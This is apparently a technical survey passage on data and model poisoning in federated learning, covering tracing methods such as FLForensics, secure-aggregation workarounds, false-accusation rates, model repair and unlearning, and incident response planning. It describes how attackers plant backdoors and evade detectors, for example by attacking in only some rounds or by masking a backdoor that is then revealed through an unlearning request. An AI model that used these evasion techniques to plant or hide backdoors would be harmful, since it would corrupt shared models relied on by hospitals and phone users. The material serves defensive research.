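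In a one-parameter model where each client's update covers a tenth of the distance to the value that best fits its data, H is −0.1. An honest client whose best value is 3.0 sends +0.10 when the shared parameter is 2.0. If the parameter then moves to 2.2, the server predicts that the client's next update will be 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is what the client sends. A client that invents its updates might send +0.30 and then +0.10, when the server predicted +0.28. But if false labels have moved a client's best value to 5.0, normal training produces +0.30 and then +0.28, so the poisoned client also matches the prediction.

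Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that FLDetector cannot detect data poisoning. An attacker who alters updates can also try to keep them consistent, as the attack in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) does. Honest clients can fail the test too. *FedRecover* (2022), a paper on repairing poisoned models, notes that FLDetector uses the same H for every client, so its predictions may be poor for a client with unusual data.

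### FLForensics: who taught the model this mistake?

FLForensics, the method that Jia and colleagues propose, starts from one wrong answer found after release. It has five steps:

1. During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates from some rounds, by default every tenth.
2. Someone finds an input x to which the model gives the attacker's label y. The server computes an influence score for each client:

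   sᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · Δᵢ,ₜ

The sum covers the saved rounds in which client i took part, and ηₜ is the server's learning rate in round t. The function ℓ is the model's error when y counts as the correct answer, so it falls as the model learns the backdoor. Each term estimates how much the client's update would have lowered ℓ.
3. The server computes another score, s′ᵢ, in the same way for an unrelated input with the same label, which can be random pixels. The server needs this score because honest clients with many examples of class y also push the model towards y.
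4. The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive.
5. For each remaining group, it divides the average s′ by the average s. It flags the group if the result is no higher than the same ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

In the scam filter, x is a scam naming the delivery company and y is "safe". The poisoned phones might average s = 0.9 and s′ = −0.1, a ratio of −0.11. Honest phones that receive almost no scams might average s = 0.6 and s′ = 0.8, a ratio of 1.33. If the groups are the same size, the combined ratio is 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47, so the server flags the poisoned phones and clears the honest ones.

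If any group remains after step 4, the last step flags at least one, even if the wrong answer was an ordinary mistake. This happens because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so the lowest group can never be above it. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest first testing whether x belongs to an attack. Their test correctly classified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

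They evaluated FLForensics on five datasets, usually with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. Every client took part in every round, and the server averaged the updates. The table shows some of the results, with those they obtained for FLDetector:

| Attack and data | FLDetector: honest flagged | FLDetector: malicious missed | FLForensics: honest flagged | FLForensics: malicious missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
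| Added trigger, CIFAR10 | 53.8% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Added trigger, MNIST | 3.8% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough, CIFAR10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Edge-case, CIFAR10 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Edge-case, tweets | 90% | 100% | 3.8% | 0% |

FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other four, it flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones.

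The comparison puts FLDetector at a disadvantage because the added-trigger and edge-case attacks in these tests only poisoned data. Even so, FLDetector caught 95% of the malicious clients on MNIST, so the claim that it cannot detect data poisoning is too strong. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it misclassified every client. It must have separated the malicious clients from the honest ones perfectly and then flagged the wrong group, presumably because the attackers were more consistent than the honest clients.

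Jia and colleagues also tried to evade their own method, FLForensics. When malicious clients attacked in a random half of the rounds, FLForensics missed 10% of them and the backdoor worked 54.5% of the time. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, it missed 35%, but the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. They conclude that an attacker must choose between evading FLForensics and attacking effectively. The results broadly support this, though a 20% success rate might be enough for a scammer.

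When the trigger was too small to work, FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged ten of the 80 honest ones. The evasion tests did not include an attacker who knows which rounds the server saves and behaves honestly in those, so the operator should choose the rounds at random and keep the choice secret.

Jia and colleagues presented FLForensics at NeurIPS in 2025, and there appears to be no published attack designed against it yet. They leave one obvious threat to future work: someone might report a crafted input, which could throw suspicion on honest clients. The method also fails against untargeted attacks, where the wrong answers have no common target.

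The main obstacle to tracing an attack to phones is that each phone participates so rarely. FLForensics worked when the server selected only 10% of clients per round, but in that test the server saved updates from every round and each client appeared in many of them. In the scam filter, 500 rounds of 1,000 phones are spread over two million phones, so each phone appears an average of 0.25 times. If the server saves every tenth round, it will hold an update from at most 2.5% of the phones.

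Hospitals take part in every round, but they are few, which makes the grouping step difficult. In these experiments, that step required at least seven members per group, and for the one dataset with only 40 clients, Jia and colleagues had to enter every client's scores twice. A consortium of ten hospitals would need a different rule for the last two steps, though the influence scores could still be informative.

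### Tracing clients under secure aggregation

FLDetector and FLForensics need to see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides. Researchers have found partial workarounds, but each one reveals some information or requires trust in another party.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server puts each client in several small, overlapping groups, sees only the sum of each group's updates, and tests whether the resulting model looks poisoned.

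Suppose nine hospitals form a three-by-three grid, and the server gets a secure sum for each row and column. If one hospital is malicious, its row and column test positive, and the culprit is where they cross. Two malicious hospitals in different rows and columns produce four crossings, so two innocent hospitals also become suspects. Three on a diagonal make all six groups test positive, and FedGT then flags every client. The grid also reduces the hospitals' privacy to that of secure aggregation among three clients instead of nine.

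*SMTFL* (2025) gives every member of a group the same score and recommends splitting the group up in later rounds so that innocent clients do not keep sharing a malicious client's score.

*FedAttr* estimates one client's update by taking several sums of client updates that include the client and several that don't, then subtracting the average of the second group from the average of the first. The other clients' updates cancel out on average but leave some noise, which protects privacy. If both groups contained the same other clients, the subtraction would reveal the update exactly, so the server checks for this and draws again if it occurs.

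The method was built to find clients that had trained on watermarked documents without permission. It found all of them within five rounds, flagged no other clients, and added 6.3% to training time. Those clients followed the protocol, so the result may not hold for attackers who alter their updates.

Testing each client's model directly for the watermark wrongly flagged 57% of innocent clients, even with full access to their updates, because the shared model already contained the watermark from earlier rounds. FedAttr instead measures how much each update changes the watermark score. An investigator looking for a backdoor should likewise measure how each update changes the backdoor's strength, since every client that downloads a backdoored model will have the backdoor.

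The influence score in FLForensics is a sum of products, so a server can calculate a group's total influence from the group's total update. A server that put each phone model in its own secure group could find out which model's updates caused the filter's mistake, without seeing any individual phone's update. It would also learn how that model's users differ from others on average. This variant is untested, and it can't scale every update to the same length before computing the scores, as FLForensics does.

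**Proofs that an update is within bounds.** The cryptographic length checks described earlier reveal only whether a hidden update passes, but they take extra computation, and some designs need more than one server. *VeilFL* compares several of these designs. RoFL needs one server and can also limit the largest single entry, while ELSA uses two servers and keeps updates private if at least one is honest. A failed proof identifies a faulty submission immediately, but a backdoor update within the limit still passes.

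Trusted hardware could run a detector on individual updates inside a protected area of a processor and release only a list of suspects or totals by cohort. The operator and clients would have to trust the chip's maker. Google's newer system for Gboard lists approved programs in a public log, where attackers could read a detection program. An investigator could not run an unlisted program on old uploads, so the operator would have to write and list its forensic program before an incident.

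In a simple commitment scheme, each client sends a signed digest along with its masked update. The digest is a short fingerprint of the update and a secret random number, and it reveals almost nothing by itself. After an incident, the operator asks the clients in a suspicious group for their updates, checks them against the digests and adds them up. If the total differs from the secure sum, at least one client committed to a different update from the one it sent, but the total doesn't show which client. This check reveals the updates of every innocent client in the group to the operator. It also works only if clients have kept their updates and agree to share them, which a malicious client can refuse to do.

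VeilFL keeps clients' updates hidden but can reveal their identities in stages. Each client joins under an anonymous credential and a pseudonym that changes every round. If two servers jointly reject a client's update as too long, or the client submits twice in one round, a committee opens a code that links the fault to the client's others. After a set number of faults, a different committee can find the client's name. Clients that cause no faults stay anonymous.

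The anonymity and tracing add about 2 milliseconds of computation for the client, 3 milliseconds for verification and 1,248 bytes of data, excluding the length check. The main drawback is that the system depends on trust. The two servers must follow the protocol and not collude, and the cryptography does not stop a corrupt committee from revealing a client's name early. VeilFL would not help with the scam filter's backdoor if every poisoned update was within the limit, because the log would contain no faults.

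### How often accusations are wrong

Suppose a federation has 100,000 clients, of which 0.1% are malicious. A detector flags 99% of the malicious clients and 1% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 999 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged clients (9%) are malicious. If 20% of all clients were malicious, as in the FLForensics tests, 96% of the clients the same detector flagged would be malicious.

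Testing the flagged clients again helps less when some honest clients look abnormal every time, as a phone might if its owner writes in a rare dialect. If errors were independent, the repeat test would flag 98 malicious clients and ten honest ones, and 91% of the accusations would be right. But if 200 of the 999 honest clients have lasting reasons to look abnormal, the repeat test flags those 200 and about eight others, and only 32% of accusations are right. Further repeats will not help much. VeilFL's fault count has the same limitation, since a bug that makes an honest client's updates too long will soon use up that client's allowance of faults.

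Published error rates are also too imprecise for large federations. If a test finds no false alarms among 80 honest clients, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, even if the clients were independent. At that rate, an operator of a phone federation with 99,900 honest clients would wrongly accuse about 3,700 of them.

Several recent papers acknowledge that detectors falsely accuse honest clients in practice. *FedSurrogate* (2026) reports that grouping updates by similarity produces many false positives when clients' data differ. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) says that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. *FedUP* (2025) reports that detectors become ineffective when most clients are malicious.

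A flag should therefore start an investigation, and the operator should look for a different kind of evidence before naming anyone. The operator can compare a flagged phone with others of the same model and language. In a hospital group, it can go back to the last good checkpoint and repeat the suspicious rounds without the flagged member. If the fault does not recur, that member's data or updates probably caused it, though perhaps by accident.

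The hospital should see the evidence and have a chance to respond. It can rerun its training on the stored data and compare the result with the update it sent, allowing for small numerical differences. A match suggests that nobody altered the update, but the labels may still be wrong, so a clinician should check a sample of them. These checks take staff time, and Kim and colleagues offer an algorithm that allocates a limited audit budget and guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable result.

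### Which records to keep

An investigator can only use records that already exist. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, say that evidence should show who acted, what changed and when, in a form that others can verify. Every record that helps with this also has some cost to privacy:

| Record | Use | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's name, or a phone's pseudonym | Links a client's actions across rounds | A lasting pseudonym shows when a phone was idle and charging |
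| Software version, device model, region, data supplier | Shows whether suspects have something in common | A rare combination can identify a person |
| Rounds joined and secure group | Shows who was present when the fault appeared | Reveals participation, which may be sensitive |
| Number of examples and length of update | Exposes exaggerated weight or size | Reveals how active a user is |
| Signed digest of the update | Shows whether an update produced later is the original | Very little |
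| Shared model and settings for every round | Dates the fault and allows checks on the server | Successive models can leak text from small groups |
| Full updates | Allows tracing with FLDetector or FLForensics | May allow reconstruction of private records |

Full updates are the most useful record to keep, but also the most dangerous. They take little space at a small scale. When Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on CIFAR10 with 100 clients, 150 saved rounds took 15 GB. The method made no errors with 50 saved rounds, but with ten it wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest clients. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who breaks into the server after training could read everything stored there. Google's 2019 system avoided this risk by storing no individual updates.

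The detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) needs a stable pseudonym for every client so that it can compare new updates with old ones. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025), which is about tracing leaked models, argues that federations of organisations must give up some anonymity to have accountability. That is reasonable for hospitals that already know one another and can agree on the terms in a contract, but it is a weak argument for tracking millions of phone users, most of whom will never be suspects.

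A hospital group can keep everything in the table and full updates from a random selection of rounds. It can encrypt the updates with a key split between the operator and an outside party, so that neither can read them alone. A phone operator can learn a good deal from the shared models and from counts of each round's participants by phone model, software version and region, leaving out any combination with only a few users. These counts can't identify one malicious phone, but they can point to a compromised phone model or a faulty app build. If the operator also keeps pseudonyms, it can change them every month and still compare episodes within the same month.

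The operator should tell clients which records it keeps and for how long. A backdoor may be found only after release, so deleting the records when training ends would be too early. The operator could keep them for a fixed period after it withdraws the model from use, but delete full updates sooner.

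## How can a poisoned model be contained and repaired?

Suppose the scam filter's operator has confirmed that the released model, from round 500, misses 48% of scams that mention the delivery company. The evidence points to one phone model. Before repairing anything, the operator has to limit the damage, and most ways of doing that take something away from honest clients.

### Containment and its costs

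| Step | What it achieves | What honest clients lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new releases | Keeps later, possibly worse versions off users' phones | Improvements, until releases resume |
| Stop training rounds | Gives the attacker no further chance to change the model | Learning from new data, such as this week's scams |
| Suspend one client | Removes a known source of bad updates | At a hospital, the model stops learning from its patients |
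| Suspend a cohort | Works even if the operator can't tell which members are bad | All the honest members stop contributing |
| Release an earlier checkpoint | Replaces the bad model quickly | Whatever the model has learned since |
| Switch the feature off | Ends the harm on every phone that gets the instruction | Protection from every other scam |

Stopping releases is the natural first step because it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Suspending a cohort is much less precise. If 2,000 of the 100,000 phones of a suspect handset model are compromised, suspending them all excludes 98,000 uncompromised ones. The suspension should block uploads but still allow downloads, since the phones' owners need the repaired federated model as much as anyone.

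Cutting a client off completely can also hide what is happening to it. *FL-NDR* (Pillai and Mathivanan, 2026) describes a federation of computer networks that learns to detect floods of hostile traffic. When the system finds a compromised member, it rejects the member's updates, restores an earlier model and blocks all traffic between that member and the other networks. In their simulation, every traffic reading from the blocked network fell to zero for nine rounds. The flood was still going on when the block ended, but the operator could not have known that from the readings.

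The bad model also remains on devices that already have it. A phone that is switched off can't receive a replacement, and one that rarely connects may run the bad one for weeks. If 98% of two million phones switch within a week, 40,000 still have the backdoor. The operator can prepare by giving each model an expiry date and having the app keep the previous version, so that a phone can fall back without a connection, but a phone that stays offline too long will also drop a good model. The operator can send online phones a temporary rule, such as flagging every message that names the delivery company, though this will also flag real delivery notices.

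Hospitals may have copied the model into their own clinical software or trained it further on local data. Those copies can also carry the backdoor, so the operator has to ask the hospitals to find and replace them.

### Why removing a client leaves its influence behind

Removing an attacker from the federation and subtracting its updates is not enough to repair the model, because honest clients computed their later updates from a model that the attacker had already changed.

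Subtracting an attacker's update can make a model worse if honest clients have already corrected most of the damage. For example, suppose a model's only parameter has settled at 3.0, the value that best fits the honest clients' data, and each honest client sends an update equal to a tenth of the distance back to 3.0. In a round of ten clients, an attacker sends +10 and the other nine send 0, so the average is +1 and the parameter jumps to 4.0. The attacker then disappears. In the next round every client sends −0.1, and after 20 rounds the parameter is down to 3.12. If the operator now subtracts the attacker's +1, the parameter falls to 2.12, much further from 3.0 than before the subtraction.

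Replaying the training from the start with only the honest clients' stored updates has the same flaw, because those updates partly correct for damage that doesn't occur in the replay. *FedRecover* tested this shortcut, and the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

### Restoring a checkpoint

The simplest sound repair is to go back to a checkpoint saved before the first bad round and continue training without the suspected clients. This requires no stored updates, but the team must know when the first bad round occurred. In the scam filter, the backdoor first appeared between rounds 171 and 180, faded by round 210 and returned after round 320. The checkpoint from round 320 may be unsafe even though it misses only about 6% of the targeted scams, the same as a clean model. It was trained from a model that had learned the backdoor, and remnants could make the backdoor easier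 to learn again.

The operator can release the checkpoint from round 320 immediately, because users need a model that behaves well now, and restart training from the round 170 checkpoint. This means repeating 330 rounds, instead of the 180 it would take from round 320. If nobody can establish when the attack began, only the initial model is certain to be clean.

Pillai and Mathivanan tested restoration with ten simulated clients, one of which flipped half its labels from round 5. They restored the checkpoint from round 2, just before that client first took part, and continued training without the client. Accuracy reached 98.81%, compared with 98.60% when there was no attack. It was 93.64% when they restored the same checkpoint but let the client back in, and 93.71% when they excluded the client but restarted from scratch. They conclude that restoring a good checkpoint and quarantining the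 client are both necessary.

That advice is sensible, but their published counts don't support it. They scored the attack-free run and the successful repair against 57,828 normal and 36,082 attack records, but all the other runs against 56,715 and 37,195. Flipping half the labels of one client, which held a tenth of the data, would shift the totals by about that much. It would also make about 5% of the test labels wrong, so even an undamaged model would score only about 93.7%, which could explain the whole gap.

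Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that the restored checkpoint need not be perfectly clean. Their method, Crab, adds up how much the malicious clients changed the combined update in each stored round, then picks the latest checkpoint at which this total is still below a fraction β of the honest clients' accumulated influence. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the repaired model's accuracy only from 81.33% to 80.48%. At 0.9, accuracy fell noticeably because the checkpoint already contained the attack. The later starting point saved few rounds in these tests because Crab usually went back to rounds 5–7 of 40 when few clients were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were. Crab saved more by leaving 40% of the rounds out of the replay.

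### Retraining without the culprits

Retraining from the initial model without the culprits removes their influence completely, provided the operator has found them all. Researchers judge every faster method against retraining. For the scam filter, it takes another 500 rounds and won't repeat the original training exactly, because many phones will have deleted their old messages. A hospital group can retrain on the same records, but each member has to provide the computing time and staff again.

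An attacker missed during tracing can also attack the retrained model. Jia and colleagues retrained an image classifier after their tracing method had missed two of the 20 attackers. The edge-case backdoor's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. They don't report how often a clean model makes the same mistake, so the remaining 5.6% could come from ordinary error, the two missed attackers, or both.

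### FedRecover

FedRecover also starts again from the initial model, but the server estimates most of the honest clients' updates instead of asking for new ones.

1. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update from every round.
2. After detection, it drops the culprits and returns to the initial model.
3. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients train as usual. The server compares each client's new updates with its stored ones from the same rounds, to estimate how that client's updates change when the model changes.
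4. In most later rounds, the server estimates the updates itself.
5. Clients still compute real updates in every tenth round, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value.

The estimate for client i in round t is:

estimated Δᵢ,ₜ = Δᵢ,ₜ + Hᵢ,ₜ(ŵₜ − wₜ)

Here Δᵢ,ₜ is the stored update, wₜ the stored shared model, ŵₜ the model under repair, and Hᵢ,ₜ the server's estimate of how the client's update responds to a change in the model. In the one-parameter example, H is −0.1. Just after the attack, the shared parameter was 4.0 and an honest client sent −0.1. In the repair, the parameter is still 3.0 at that point, so the estimated update is −0.1 − 0.1 × (3.0 − 4.0) = 0, which is exactly what the client would have sent.

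Clients compute real updates in at least 222 of 2,000 training rounds: the first 20, the last five and 197 in between. That is 11% of the work of retraining, which fits the 88% average saving *FedRecover* reports for one of its tests.

The mathematical guarantee is limited. Let M be the largest error in any estimate, and suppose each client's error function curves upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least μ. If the operator has found every culprit and the server uses plain averaging with a small enough learning rate η, the repaired model ends up within this distance of the retrained one:

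ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

For small η this is about 2M/μ, so better estimates give a closer match. But neural networks' error functions don't curve upwards everywhere, so for them the evidence comes from experiments.

Those experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, shopping records and phone sensor data, mostly with 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious. FedRecover performed nearly as well as retraining on all four datasets. On the digits, with 40 malicious clients and trimmed-mean aggregation, FedRecover and retraining both cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, and both models had a 7% error rate.

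The experiments also covered errors in the list of attackers. When some attackers escaped detection, the repair stayed about as accurate as retraining, except under plain averaging once 40% or more escaped. Wrongly removing up to half the honest clients also made little difference, but many clients held examples of each digit, so those that remained could still supply them. If a children's hospital is the only member with children's scans, wrongly removing it would leave no other source of those scans.

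CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten categories, is harder than any of the four datasets. Jiang and colleagues tested FedRecover on CIFAR10 after a backdoor attack by half the clients. Crab reached only 46.61% accuracy, which they report was significantly better than FedRecover's. They also saw FedRecover's error jump to extreme values during repairs.

This is a serious warning, but the photographs are not the only possible cause. In *FedRecover*'s tests, each client normally trained on a single small batch per round, so its update was close to one gradient, which is what the formula predicts. Jiang and colleagues' clients did five rounds of local training before each upload, and the run lasted only 40 rounds. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), clients made five passes over their data per round, and FedRecover reached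 only 92.7% accuracy even on handwritten digits, against 97.8% for retraining. Long local training may therefore be as much of a problem as difficult images.

FedRecover is also poorly suited to phones. With its default settings, the server needs two new updates from a client, each for a round in which it also has an old update from that client. But in the scam filter, the average phone took part only 0.25 times in 500 rounds.

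### FedEraser and later unlearning methods

Federated unlearning removes a client's past influence without full retraining, whether the client was malicious or simply wants its data deleted. FedEraser, an early method, takes the length of each update from the past and its direction from the present. The server stores updates at fixed intervals. To repair the model, it returns to the initial version, has the honest clients train again, and rescales each new update:

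repaired update = ‖Δ_old‖ × Δ_new / ‖Δ_new‖

If a client's old update had length 0.5 and its new one is (+0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1, the server rescales the new one to (+0.3, −0.4). With an interval of five, the server replays only a fifth of the rounds. But the old lengths come from the poisoned training, when honest clients may have been making large corrections. Crab uses the same rescaling, but starts from its chosen checkpoint and replays only the rounds in which the model changed most.

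Zhao, Li and colleagues propose FAUN, which starts from the poisoned model instead. It averages each malicious client's last ten updates to estimate the direction in which that client was pushing the model. It then searches for a small addition that would make the push as harmful as possible on a clean dataset held by the server, and moves the model the opposite way. (This description follows the paper's text, because a sign in the printed formulas would repeat the attack.) Honest clients train throughout, and after about ten rounds they continue without these corrections.

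The comparison below used handwritten digits, with six malicious clients out of 20 and 200 rounds of original training:

| Repair | Accuracy after an untargeted attack | Success of a backdoor after repair | Time for the untargeted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 99.8% | – |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 376 s |
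| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 790 s |

FedRecover and FedEraser are meant to be faster than retraining, but both took longer in this test. FedRecover reduces the clients' work by giving the server more, so it can easily be slower in a simulation that counts both. FedEraser replayed all 200 rounds, which removed its main advantage. The order differs in other tests. In a CIFAR10 test reported in *FedCARE* (2026), FedEraser took 1,429 seconds and reached 78.3% accuracy, while retraining took 7,892 seconds and reached 80.0%. *FedCARE* also proposes a new method, which took 200 seconds and reached 79.4%.

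FAUN's speed advantage is uncertain because it ran for 50 rounds while the other methods had 200, and the comparison doesn't show how good a retrained model would have been after 50. FAUN did remain effective on the harder CIFAR10 photographs, where it raised accuracy from 31.3% after an untargeted attack to 82.2%, close to the 84.5% from retraining.

Like FLTrust, FAUN depends on clean data at the server. An operator with such data could also just train the poisoned model on it. In *FedRecover*'s tests on digits, this took about 1,000 clean examples to work as well as FedRecover, and worked much worse when the mix of digits differed from that in the clients' data. *FedUP* instead removes some of the model's weights and then lets the model recover over a few rounds of training.

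### What the operator has to store

Suppose a federation trains for 1,000 rounds with 100 clients per round, and the model has 10 million parameters of four bytes each. One update takes 40 MB, so all of them take:

1,000 × 100 × 40 MB = 4 TB

| Method | What the server keeps | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | Every update | 4 TB |
| Crab | Updates from 60% of rounds and 70% of clients in each | 1.7 TB |
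| FedEraser, every fifth round | A fifth of the updates | 0.8 TB |
| FAUN | Updates from the last ten rounds | 40 GB |
| Restoring a checkpoint | The shared model from every round | 40 GB |

FAUN uses only the culprits' updates, but the server has to keep everyone's because it doesn't know in advance who the culprits will be.

Four terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive. For a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, *FedRecover* estimates that storing the updates would take about 100 TB even with a small image network, which is still manageable for a data centre. The privacy risk of keeping the updates is harder to accept, and *PDLRecover* (2025) is one attempt at more private recovery.

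FedRecover, Crab, FedEraser and FAUN can't work as designed under basic secure aggregation, because the server has no individual updates to store. An operator therefore has to choose between basic secure aggregation and these methods before training starts. With secure aggregation on, the operator can still restore checkpoints and retrain, since both need only the shared models and a way to exclude the suspected clients.

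### Checking the repair

The operator first repeats the original attack on the repaired model. For the scam filter, staff write new scams that mention the delivery company, worded differently from those they used to locate the fault, and compare the miss rate with a clean model's 6%. They then train for a few dozen more rounds without the suspects and test again, in case the backdoor was only dormant. In the test federation, the red team can also rerun the attack from the clients to check whether they can still poison the model.

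Backdoor success rates after repair need to be compared with the rate a perfect model would score. Jiang and colleagues report a rate of about 10% after repair, but a perfect model would score the same on their test because about a tenth of the images belonged to the attacker's target class. *FedRecover* avoids this problem by excluding those images.

Some papers also use membership inference to check whether the removed clients' data can still be detected in the model, which is separate from whether the attack still works. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' tests, FedEraser cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.1%, but after the untargeted attack, membership inference still succeeded 69.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This result matters if the client had asked the operator to delete its data, but much less if the operator only wants a safe model.

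The next check is accuracy for each cohort, because removing suspected clients also removes their data, which can make the model less accurate for the people that data represented. If children's scans make up 5% of a test set and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points. Crab could cause this kind of harm even if no client is falsely accused, because it stores updates from the 70% of clients whose updates most resemble the average. A children's hospital with unusual scans might therefore be missing from the rounds that the server replays. If a cohort loses accuracy, the operator can recheck the evidence against its members, look for other clients with similar data, or keep using an older model for that cohort if it is safe.

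### When the request to unlearn is the attack

A client can also ask for unlearning in bad faith. It trains the model on examples that plant a backdoor and on others that mask it, so the backdoor barely works and the model passes the release tests. Then it asks the operator to delete the masking examples. *BadFU* (2025) reports that in a CIFAR10 test, the backdoor's success rate rose from 14.69% to 85.59% after unlearning, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed (83.70% before, 83.85% after).

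A more exact unlearning method would not help, because even a model retrained from scratch without the masking examples would still learn from the poisoned ones. The operator may be legally required to delete the masking examples, so it should treat the result as a new model and repeat every release test. It can also compare the models before and after the deletion and investigate any input for which their outputs differ sharply.

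### Letting suspended clients return

Suspended clients should rejoin only after someone has fixed the cause, for example by replacing a bad app build or correcting a contractor's labels. Pillai and Mathivanan set two other conditions. The shared model must have recovered to 98% of its normal accuracy, and the client's own model must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the shared one.

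Neither condition shows that the client is safe, because the first concerns only the shared model and the second is easy to meet. A client starts each round from a copy of the shared model and changes it only slightly. An update at right angles to the shared model would pass even if it were almost a third as long as the model, and a backdoor can be far smaller.

A better test is to compare the updates themselves, or to calculate each round's result with and without the returning clients, as in the live exercise. The second method keeps the result without those clients until the other passes the attack and cohort tests.

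The operator can then readmit the clients in small numbers. Before the incident, the suspect phone model supplied about 95 of the 1,000 phones in an average round. If the server admits ten per round at first and clips their updates to length τ, together they can move the shared model by at most 1% of ητ per round. A hospital that had 25% of the weight might return with 5%. An attacker can behave well during this trial and attack later, so the operator should raise the limits slowly and keep a checkpoint from just before the clients return.

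## What must a federation's incident response plan contain that an ordinary one lacks?

Tracing an attack, repairing the model and readmitting suspended clients all need work from people the operator does not employ. A federation's incident response plan should identify these people and state what they may decide and how to reach them at night. An ordinary plan gives these details only for one organisation and its contractors.

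*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current guidance. It divides the work into six functions, of which Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The guidance no longer gives detailed procedures, because these change too often and vary too much between technologies.

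For AI systems, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) supplies some of that detail. It covers five designs: a basic language model, one with memory, one that looks up documents, an agent that uses tools, and an agent that also looks up documents. It doesn't cover federated training, and some of its advice doesn't carry over. For example, its advice after a poisoning attack is to "remove poisoned data". The sample procedure for finding such data is to open a single training file on a local disk, look for odd labels or a shifted distribution, and have a person review the results.

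A federation has no such file. The operator could send the same scan to every hospital and ask for the results, but even honest hospitals' results would differ, and a malicious member could return false ones. The recommended logs are also of limited use because they record prompts, answers and tool calls, but not who took part in a training round.

NIST's guidance comes closer, because Nelson and colleagues expect outsiders to take part in a response, though mostly as contracted suppliers. They also mention partner organisations that are "peers without authority over each other", which describes a hospital federation well, but they discuss only how such partners share information and resources.

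### Preparing for an incident

Nelson and colleagues recommend up-to-date inventories of hardware, software, suppliers' services and data. A federation's operator owns little of this, so it needs an inventory of its clients. For each hospital, the inventory should list the scanners, the version of the training software, the labelling contractor, the company that manages the computers, and two contacts who answer at any hour. For phones, counts by model, app version and region are enough. The inventory should let staff find out within minutes which members share a given supplier. The operator should restrict access to the inventory, because an attacker could use it to pick the supplier that serves the most hospitals.

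The plan also needs its own definition of an incident. NIST's legal definition covers events that endanger information "without lawful authority" and violations of law or security policy. A contractor's honest labelling mistake may be neither, yet it can damage the model as badly as an attack. A federation can define an incident by its effect, such as an unexplained rise of five percentage points in any cohort's miss rate. Staff can then start work without first deciding whether anyone meant harm.

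Nelson and colleagues say that a response policy should name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. In a hospital federation, this involves separate decisions with different costs:

- Pausing the training rounds is cheap and easy to reverse, so the engineer on duty should be able to do it alone for 24 hours.
- Suspending one member's uploads affects that member's patients and reputation. It should take two people, and the member should receive written reasons within a day.
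- Withdrawing the model from wards is a clinical decision. The operator can recommend it, but each hospital needs someone who can order it at any hour.

A suspension should also have an end date. NIST suggests considering how long a containment measure will last, whether for hours, for two weeks or permanently. If a suspension lapses unless somebody renews it, a client is less likely to be permanently excluded on a weak suspicion because nobody reviewed the suspension.

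### Collecting evidence from many parties

The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain an attack. In a federation, no single party can do this, because the operator has the shared models and the list of participants, each hospital has its labels and training logs, and the supplier has the records of who built and released its software.

The plan should include a preservation notice, which the operator sends before asking any hospital to make repairs. The notice tells each hospital to copy its label files, software version, training log and latest update, and to send back only a cryptographic hash of each copy. The records stay at the hospital, and the operator can later use the hashes to check whether anyone has changed the copies.

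The operator may also be at fault, so an outside party should hold the model fingerprints. Mohammed and colleagues point out that this possibility affects who can verify the evidence and how to assign responsibility. A hospital that has kept a fingerprint of every model it received can check the operator's account.

Most phones can't supply this kind of evidence. The operator can buy phones of the suspect model or ask for volunteers, but it should assume that any evidence its servers didn't record is lost.

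### Writing to clients who may be victims or suspects

A hospital that sends harmful updates may have an attacker on its staff, an intruder in its network or a faulty program from a supplier. On the first day, the operator usually can't tell which, so its message to the hospital should not guess at the cause. The message should give the facts, such as the training rounds involved and the kind of error that increased, and list what to preserve, what the operator has suspended and whom to call.

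The operator should save its own records before sending the message, in case the recipient is responsible and destroys evidence. It should also write to two people at the hospital, because the person who runs the training could be the suspect.

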